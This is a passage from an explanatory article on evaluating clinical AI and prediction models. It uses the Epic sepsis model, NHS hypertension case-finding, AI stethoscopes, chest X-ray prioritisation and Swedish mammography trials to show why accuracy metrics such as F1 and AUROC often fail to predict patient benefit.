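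The usual method, counting once per stay, favours the model because it uses information that isn't available when an alert fires. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. If a patient sets off a false alarm on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, this method doesn't count the false alarm, even though a nurse seeing it on Monday can't know that sepsis will follow. Patients without sepsis also went home sooner, so they had less time to set off a false alarm.

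Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues muted the model for eight hours after each alert, its AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced useful ones that would have followed. Counting every prediction has drawbacks too, since the result depends on the time window. Wong and colleagues used windows of 4 and 12 hours and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86, well above the figure from Boston.

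As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first one.

### Patients missing from the test

Researchers often exclude records with missing or poor-quality data, and the excluded patients may be the ones whose outcomes are harder to predict. The revised Epic model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of care unless standard blood count results are back, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients without a blood count who met the sepsis definition within the first hour. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15% in Oregon, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan.

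The model could give no usable warning for those patients. Of every 100 patients with sepsis at Michigan, the study excluded 30, and the model would catch 60% of the other 70, or 42. Its sensitivity for all patients with sepsis would be 42% instead of 60%, but F1 would only drop from 0.21 to 0.20, so someone comparing the F1 scores would hardly notice the additional missed patients.

The size of this gap depends on how quickly a hospital can take and analyse blood, which has nothing to do with the model. Other studies keep only complete records, which tends to over-represent patients whose doctors were worried enough to test them thoroughly.

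### Other hospitals and later years

The first Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in the external tests that Tuttle and colleagues list. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model also did poorly at two county emergency departments in Texas, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 encounters for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Within a six-hour window, it had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%, for an F1 of 0.10. The median warning time was zero minutes.

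A cut-off chosen for the revised model at one hospital may not work at another, even if the model still ranks patients well there. A cut-off of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while a cut-off of 37 caught the same share at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more cases. The model also did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, than at the other two sites, where sepsis more often began later in the stay, when it is harder to predict.

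A fall in AUROC at a new hospital doesn't always mean that a model is broken, since a different mix of patients can lower a prognostic model's AUROC. Van Amsterdam considers a change in only one of AUROC and calibration a better sign than no change in either, because no change probably means that the new patients were too similar to the original ones for the test to be informative. Sepsis models are hard to classify as prognostic or diagnostic because they use both the causes of sepsis and its early effects.

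Patients and practice also change over time at a single hospital. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives dataset shift, a change in the patients or data a model receives, as one possible reason, and adds that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are stretched. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. The alert cut-off that suited other patients was wrong for those with COVID-19.

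The language model in a hospital's system can change after it is tested. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two models of different sizes from one vendor read the same 1,500 hospital discharge summaries and choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Switching to the larger model changed the answer for nearly half of the notes, and rewording the instructions changed it for about one in eight. Murin had no human labels and so measured disagreement, not accuracy. The larger model's answers may well have been better, since it used vague catch-all categories for 26% of notes, compared with 44% for the smaller one. But if a vendor replaces the model, the F1 score from the original test no longer describes the system.

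### Test data that many teams have used

A test set gives an unbiased result only the first time it is used. Suppose 20 teams each build a model with a true sensitivity of 90% and test it on the same 100 patients with the condition. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will, by chance, have a measured sensitivity of about 95% on average. The winning team publishes that figure, but the next hospital to use the model gets 90%. In practice many teams also adjust their models after seeing how earlier ones did on the same data, which inflates scores further. The 30 public image collections that Godau and colleagues used had appeared in at least 53 other papers in little more than three years.

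Language models add the risk that a model saw the test during training. Training text from the internet may include a public benchmark and its answers, and the model can then repeat an answer without being able to work it out. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists this contamination, memorisation, and benchmarks on which most models already score near the top among the reasons why good test results often don't lead to useful systems. It doesn't measure how much each contributes. A hospital can avoid the problem by testing on records it has never published, provided that nobody used them to tune the model.

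### High blood pressure in north-west London

The National Health Service (NHS) in north-west London commissioned a consultancy to build a model that finds people with undiagnosed high blood pressure. The firm trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on personal details such as age and ethnicity and on census data about each person's neighbourhood. It left out medicines and other illnesses so that the model wouldn't favour people who often see a doctor. In May 2023 the model made predictions for 1.8 million people aged 16 or over who had no diagnosis of the condition.

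*Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* (Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictions with the next year of medical records. Doctors had not yet acted on the predictions, so the model couldn't influence who was diagnosed. The team counted people as positive if their doctor diagnosed hypertension during the year, and as negative if they had a blood pressure reading but no diagnosis. The main analysis excluded the other 81% of people, whose status was unknown.

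Among the 341,238 people whose hypertension status was known, the model flagged 10,065 of the 16,061 who had it and 127,840 of the 325,177 who didn't. Its sensitivity was 62.7%, its specificity 60.7% and its AUROC 0.67.

Ihenetu and colleagues estimate the PPV at 31.5% to 42.9% and conclude that a positive prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. They calculated this from published estimates that 22.4% to 32% of adults have hypertension. Those estimates seem to include people who already have a diagnosis, but the model ran only on people without one. The paper also mentions an estimate of 83,000 undiagnosed people in the area, about 4.6% of those the model assessed. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of about 7%, close to the 7.3% in the raw counts, and an F1 of 0.13. The true PPV may be somewhat higher, because specificity rose by 17 percentage points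 when the team counted everyone of unknown status as negative. Even at a prevalence of 32%, F1 would be only 0.51, compared with 0.48 from flagging everyone.

Much of what the model did amounted to sorting people by age.

| Age | Flagged by the model | Diagnosed within a year, among people with a known status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 39 | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 55.7% | 6.4% |
| 70 to 79 | 96.2% | 7.8% |

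The model flagged 17 of 485,253 people in their thirties, although doctors diagnosed 1,288 people of that age during the year. Ihenetu and colleagues then fitted a simple regression on age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. Its sensitivity was 62.8% and its specificity was 61.0%, practically the same as the random forest's.

Errors also differed between ethnic groups after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. The model raised the most false alarms for Black patients and the fewest for White patients. It was also most likely to detect hypertension in Black patients who had it and least likely to detect it in White patients who had it. People in poorer areas got more correct flags and more false alarms than people in richer ones.

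Ihenetu and colleagues advise using the model to decide whom to invite for a blood pressure check rather than to make decisions about individual patients. They suggest running it only in the groups where it works well, or adding other ways to find cases in the groups where it doesn't, especially younger people. The NHS already offers people aged 40 to 74 a health check every five years, so a model that mostly flags older people finds them only a little sooner. They recommend a simpler model when it is just as accurate, because staff can see how it reaches its predictions. They also want the local health service to monitor the model over time and compare its costs with its benefits.

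### Language models on unprocessed records

Language models that do well on prepared collections of clinical text face a harder task in a real hospital record, where documents may give different values for the same fact. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models on questions for US heart disease registries, which trained hospital staff normally fill in by hand. Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones.

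In a pilot with three patients at one hospital, the team worked out which documents could answer which questions. A question about medical history had an average of 89 candidate documents per patient, and the model classified fewer than half of them as containing a usable answer. The main test used 25 patients and 232 questions at a second hospital. Two experts independently answered every question before seeing any of the model's output, and then resolved their disagreements.

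The model's answer matched the experts' exactly in 87% of 4,214 cases and partly in 2%. It was wrong in 9% and gave no answer in 1%. The two experts agreed with each other about 98% of the time. Accuracy averaged 96% for questions such as whether a patient had received a particular drug, and 62% for questions about when something happened. The model got the patient's arrival time right in 20% of cases and the reason for the visit to the catheter laboratory in 12%. Accuracy on questions that needed clinical interpretation did not differ reliably from accuracy on the timing questions.

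Easy questions that apply to almost every patient also raise the overall figure. Accuracy was 89.6% across all answers but 84.0% when each question had equal weight. On the questions where accuracy was below 80%, the model's PPV was under 60%, so its F1 on them must have been below 0.75. The researchers had told the model to decline to answer when unsure, but even on the timing questions it declined only 4.9% of the time.

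The 62% comes from at most about 100 answers, since there were four timing questions and 25 patients. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. In the main test, the model saw only the documents that people had picked out for each question, so a model reading the whole record might do worse, though a newer one might do better. The records already included discharge summaries, so the model wasn't assessing patients as they arrived, although the title calls the study prospective and the experts did fix their answers in advance.

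Errors about time affect more than registries. If a team used such a system to turn notes into training data for a sepsis model, some of the times would be wrong, and the test data could include information recorded after the time of the prediction.

### When results did hold up

Several models have done about as well on new patients as on past records. Great Ormond Street Hospital's model of length of stay had an average F1 of 0.76 on live admissions, in line with its earlier test. The revised Epic model matched its developer's AUROC at four health systems and also at the hospitals near Boston, where its AUROC was 0.86 per stay. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, published in 2016, describes a model for emergency departments. Before switching it on, its developers aimed for a sensitivity of 80%, with false alarms for about 7.2% of patients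 without sepsis. The model reached a sensitivity of 76% and raised fewer false alarms than the target.

Local data contributed to most of these results. Great Ormond Street tested its model on its own patients, and the four health systems adjusted the Epic model to theirs. Nobody had adjusted the model near Boston, but the researchers there used the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to develop it. The first Epic model had neither advantage at Michigan. Michigan wasn't among the three health systems that supplied the model's training data, and it judged the model by a different definition of sepsis.

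The 2016 model's developers had earlier tried an alert based on fixed rules, after overestimating how well it would work. A first attempt at screening by nurses had also raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped paying attention. So this time the developers chose the cut-off to limit false alarms, accepting that the model would miss a few more patients.

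## Whether acting on the output improves care

A model can do as well on new patients as it did on past records and still change nothing for them, because it only produces a flag. Care improves only if someone sees the flag, believes it, can act on it, and does so in time, and if the action helps. Researchers calculate F1 before any of those steps, so the score is the same whether or not they happen.

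The losses at each step compound. The invented classifier flags 90 of the 100 clinic patients who have the condition. The table shows how many of those 100 remain after each later step, using invented shares.

| Step | Share who get past it | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 90% | 90 |
| A clinician sees the flag | 80% | 72 |
| The clinician believes it | 75% | 54 |
| The clinic has an appointment or treatment to offer | 67% | 36 |
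| It comes soon enough to matter | 75% | 27 |
| The treatment works | 33% | 9 |

Nine patients benefit. Flagging all 100 would raise that to ten, while persuading clinicians to believe every correct flag would raise it to 12. Nine is an overestimate if doctors would have found some of these patients anyway, as they had already done with most of the sepsis cases that the first Epic model caught at Michigan.

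### Outputs that never reach a patient

Google Health's eye-screening software in Thailand is an early example. It checked for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for review, and results could take ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the software was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

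Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to refuse poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Clinics with slow internet connections also fell behind, because the software ran on remote computers. One nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

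An F1 score calculated only on the photographs that the software accepted would leave out the patients whose photographs it rejected. If the software rejects the photographs of 21 out of 100 patients with the disease and detects the disease in 91% of the other 79, it correctly identifies 72 of the 100. The 21 patients with rejected photographs would need a second trip to get a result.

Google's system did better in a larger study in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, who got their results on the spot. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image, and both had a specificity of about 95%. Its PPV was 79.2%, which gives an F1 of 0.85. But the study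 excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the software saved anyone's sight.

A more recent failure involved an AI stethoscope. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive the device and training or to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, then give a yes or no for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a benefit.

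Clinicians at the practices with the device used it for only 12,725 examinations, fewer than two per 100 of their 701,933 registered patients. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the lead researchers says that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not work well with their electronic records.

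The stethoscope was used so little that the trial was unlikely to detect an effect. In the comparison practices, about 2.3 patients per 1,000 received a new heart failure diagnosis. At that rate, the 12,725 people examined with the stethoscope would include about 30 new cases. If the device doubled that number, it would add 30 cases to the 1,342 recorded in the practices that had it, a rise of about 2%. The patients examined were probably at higher risk than average, so the rise could be larger, but a modest rise would still be hard to detect.

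Patients examined with the device were nearly twice as likely as others to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure, and three times as likely to have an irregular rhythm detected. This is much weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because doctors tend to listen to the hearts of people they are already worried about. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that the device had to do better than an ordinary stethoscope and a doctor's own judgement. Doctors can often detect the most common serious rhythm problem just by taking a pulse.

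### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive too many false alarms stop responding to alarms, including the correct ones, which is called alert fatigue. In the invented clinic, 90 of the 1,080 flags are correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, staff spend 180 hours on them, or two hours for each patient found. After a few weeks of finding that 11 out of 12 flags are false, many staff would start skipping them.

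A less sensitive model can therefore help more patients. Suppose a stricter cut-off gives the classifier a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, so it correctly flags 70 patients and raises 198 false alarms. If staff follow up 90% of the stricter version's flags but only half of the original's, they reach 63 patients with the stricter version and 45 with the original. But the stricter version's F1 on the balanced test set is 0.81, compared with the original's 0.90, so a team that chose by F1 would reach fewer patients.

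The same happens when staff are willing but short of time. If the clinic has 300 follow-up appointments and assigns them at random among the 1,080 flagged patients, about 25 will go to people with the condition. The stricter version flags only 268 people, so all 70 of its true positives get an appointment. A model that also showed staff a ranking of patients by risk would let the clinic use its appointments better.

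### Trusting the model too much or too little

A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the accuracy of a clinician who uses it. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose judging AI systems by how much they change what a person can do. That change may be negative if people rely on the system too much.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of this bias comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

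| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a radiologist using a model would be. If the model is right a share *a* of the time, the radiologist's accuracy is *a* times the middle column plus (1 − *a*) times the last one. With a model that is right 90% of the time, an inexperienced radiologist would be right 74% of the time and a very experienced one 79%, both worse than the model alone. Even with a perfect model, neither would be right much more than 80% of the time, because radiologists sometimes overrule correct suggestions.

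The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since users would soon stop trusting a real product that gave wrong suggestions in 30% of cases. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar problem in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. People defer more when an output is hard to check. Showing them the model's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

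Clinicians can also ignore correct model output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for physicians with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

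Results may depend on how clinicians use the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later randomised trial in which help from GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. It also cites work suggesting larger gains when physicians are trained in AI or the system is part of a shared diagnostic process.

Doctors may also copy AI output less in real consultations than in experiments. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. Its F1 was 0.57, no better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, but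 the classifier would have scored the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it was too crude to detect the chatbot's influence.

### Members of the public and language models

People without medical training are even less likely to spot a wrong answer or ask the right question. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led randomised study, measured how much a language model helps them. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever source they would normally use at home.

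| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants using a model did no better than the comparison group on either task. Some left out important details when they described the symptoms. In many other conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant left it out of the final answer.

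All three models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. But the older ones already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description, so greater medical knowledge could add little on that task. To help people more, newer models would have to ask about missing symptoms and make clear which of several possibilities matters most. The participants were also acting out a situation, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully.

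### Faster reports and the same wait

A hospital may believe a flag and still be unable to act on it any sooner. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in England, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The software marks abnormalities on the image, and earlier tests had found it highly sensitive and specific, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study run alongside the trial. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could read those first. Readers could see its marks on the other days too, so the trial tested only the effect of moving X-rays up the queue.

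| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, counting only scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

The only statistically significant change was in the time to the report. The stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ. The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the 46 days that patients waited for a diagnosis, so starting every later step 13 hours earlier would have made no noticeable difference. National guidance asks for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 of the 13,347 scans in the trial took place within that time. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that hospitals lacked the staff and scanner time to act on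 a quicker report.

The software marked an abnormality on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, while the human reports recorded one for 472. In 53 patients, the software marked an abnormality and the report called the X-ray normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. Clinicians may have dismissed correct flags, or the software may have marked a harmless feature elsewhere on the image. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reader clearly made a mistake.

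The software's false alarms were also a burden. The software and the report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of them and found something that needed action in 4,994, about one in five. The paper's figure of 6,750 seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Readers said they could dismiss most of the false alarms quickly once they knew the software's weaknesses.

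### Accurate predictions that do harm

Clinicians can see a prediction, believe it and act on it at once, and still take the wrong action. Many models predict patient outcomes, and doctors may use them to decide who is worth treating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model can harm patients, and that the harm can make the model look more accurate.

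"When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies" gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

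Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and has always given them all radiotherapy. The treatment prevents 20 deaths within six months in the fast-growing group and none in the slow-growing group. The model flags everyone with a fast-growing tumour as likely to die within six months, so the hospital stops treating them.

| | Everyone treated | Only unflagged patients treated |
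|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 67% |
| PPV | 60% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes twenty more deaths, yet every measure of accuracy in the table improves because the model predicted those deaths. Auditors who looked only at F1 or AUROC would conclude that the model works even better in practice than on past records, while 100 patients with slow-growing tumours continue to have side effects for no benefit.

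Doctors do use predictions of poor outcomes to decide against treatment. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which van Amsterdam and colleagues mention, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. Withholding treatment can be right, because some treatments are futile for some patients. But a prediction of early death can't show that a treatment is futile, because it doesn't compare how long the patient would live with and without it. The risk of wrongly withholding treatment is greatest for groups that have received poor care in the past. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them, and if doctors respond by withholding treatment, the poor care continues.

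In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicts a 60% risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours and 80% of them now die. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on its predictions has not helped anyone. If a group's risk is the same as before, either its treatment didn't change or the change made no difference.

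### When prevention makes a model look worse

When a model predicts something that clinicians can prevent, acting on its predictions can improve care while lowering its F1 score. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate. Without intervention, 60 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 40 of the 900 it doesn't flag, which gives an F1 of 0.60. Nurses then give the flagged patients extra care and prevent 40 of the 60 deteriorations. Because only 20 of the 100 flagged patients now deteriorate, PPV falls from 60% to 20%, sensitivity from 60% to 33% and F1 from 0.60 to 0.25.

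The model has prevented 40 of the 100 deteriorations, but its records make it appear to be failing. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch it off, or retrain it on the new data so that it gives low risk scores to the patients it used to flag. If nurses then stopped giving those patients extra care, the deteriorations would return.

Whether a rise in AUROC after deployment is a good or bad sign therefore depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this for two groups of patients, where doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one.

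| Who gets treatment now | Treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row and the deterioration example in the first. Real hospitals have more than two kinds of patient and rarely treat everybody or nobody, so the table is a warning against simple readings of AUROC, not a tool for diagnosing a particular model. A fall in AUROC can also have an ordinary cause, such as a change in the patients. But in simulations by Van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models whose AUROC rose were fairly common under realistic conditions, and some rises exceeded 0.1. US and European regulators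 recommend monitoring models after deployment, but Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the plans centre on predictive performance, which can't be used to distinguish these cases.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a classifier can improve care comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the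 cancers found later. The F1 scores and false alarms in the table are calculated from these papers' figures.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
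| F1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Their F1 score was 0.44, which would look like a failure in most machine-learning papers, but it was low because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. The score measures the radiologists and software together, and that combined performance is what matters to the women.

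Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are often more aggressive, and a screening programme that finds important cancers earlier should have fewer of them. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI did not raise their rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that aim but did not show that AI reduced the rate. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

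Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. So most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, so finding them early would be useful. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and about half of the extra non-invasive ones were high-grade, which makes them more likely to cause harm. But the trial covered only one round of screening, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were harmful, and it doesn't report deaths. Results may also differ in other countries or with less experienced radiologists (AJMC, 2026).

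### What separates the successes from the failures

In MASAI, the software took over a task that limited the programme because radiologists' time is scarce. In LungIMPACT, scanners and appointments were scarce, and the software sped up a step that accounted for little of the wait. MASAI recalled only 8% more women, so the clinics doing follow-up tests had very little extra work.

The systems also differed in how much extra work they required. In MASAI, the software processed every mammogram in the AI group before a radiologist opened it and reduced the number of readings. The AI stethoscope was an additional device that a doctor had to remember to use in a short appointment, and most patients never encountered it. In a Nigerian trial, by contrast, researchers randomly assigned 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers individually, and an AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of identifying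 a weakly pumping heart (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). That trial took place in hospitals with different patients, so greater use of the device may not be the only reason for the better result.

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 randomised trials of AI in heart care, including the Nigerian one. In 22 of them, AI significantly improved the main measure, but that measure was usually part of the process of care, such as the time needed to read a scan. The other nine found no significant effect. One of the nine used a risk model to choose which of 1,880 British patients to test for atrial fibrillation, and its result was compatible with anything from a moderate fall in diagnoses to a large rise.

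Clinical decision support based on images was associated with 26% fewer major events such as heart attacks (confidence interval 4% to 42%), but Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of all the pooled evidence as low or very low. Only seven of the 31 trials had a low risk of bias. Two thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year, which is often too short to see whether an earlier diagnosis helped.

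Changing what happens after an X-ray is flagged can matter more than flagging it. Woznitza and colleagues earlier tested a system in which radiographers read chest X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The study included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its patients got CT scans promptly, while those in LungIMPACT still had to wait.

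## What evidence can justify deployment

A hospital can check the premises behind the inference from a high F1 score to deployment one at a time, starting with the quickest check, and stop when one fails. Recalculating a paper's results takes an afternoon and is enough to rule out some models. A controlled trial can take years, and a hospital can't run one the size of the Swedish breast screening study for every model it wants to install. It rarely needs to, because only models that have passed the quicker checks need a trial.

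The table applies this to the invented classifier. In this example, doctors in the clinic of 10,000 patients would follow up anyone with a risk of 5% or more, so they would accept up to 19 false alarms per patient found. This threshold and the other limits are invented. A real hospital should choose its own and write them down before it sees any results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing number afterwards.

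| Step | Premise it tests | Result that should stop the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation on paper | The test set has the clinic's prevalence, and the metric weighs errors as they matter to patients | More than 19 false alarms per patient found |
| Validation on consecutive local records | The model can tell patients apart, and the cases and controls in the study resemble the clinic's patients | A false-alarm rate above 17%, or a sensitivity that could plausibly be below 75% |
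| Silent trial | Results on past records hold for new patients | The same limits, counting only flags that arrive in time to be useful |
| Small supervised introduction | Staff see the flags, believe them and can act on them | Staff check fewer than two thirds of the flags, or the follow-up does serious harm |
| Controlled trial | Acting on the output improves care | No benefit large enough to justify the false alarms |
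| Monitoring | All of the above stay true | Results cross one of these limits and the team can't fix the cause |

### On paper and on past records

The first step requires the sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off and an estimate of the clinic's prevalence. If a paper or vendor gives only F1, the hospital should ask for the four confusion matrix counts. At 1% prevalence, the classifier finds 90 patients and raises 990 false alarms, or 11 per patient found. That ratio is acceptable at a 5% threshold but not at 10%.

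The same arithmetic in reverse gives the limit on false alarms for the next step. Finding 90 patients justifies up to 90 × 19 = 1,710 false alarms, or 17% of the 9,900 people without the condition. If sensitivity were only 70%, the limit would fall to 13%.

Next, the hospital runs the model on the records of every patient who came to the clinic during a past period, including the unclear cases. Ten thousand records contain about 100 patients with the condition, and if the classifier finds 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 83% to 94%. If it wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900 patients, the interval for its false-alarm rate is much narrower, from 9.4% to 10.6%. But if these patients resemble the symptomatic controls described earlier, 30% of whom the classifier wrongly flagged, there would be 33 false alarms for each patient found. The hospital could then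 drop the classifier, having used only staff time.

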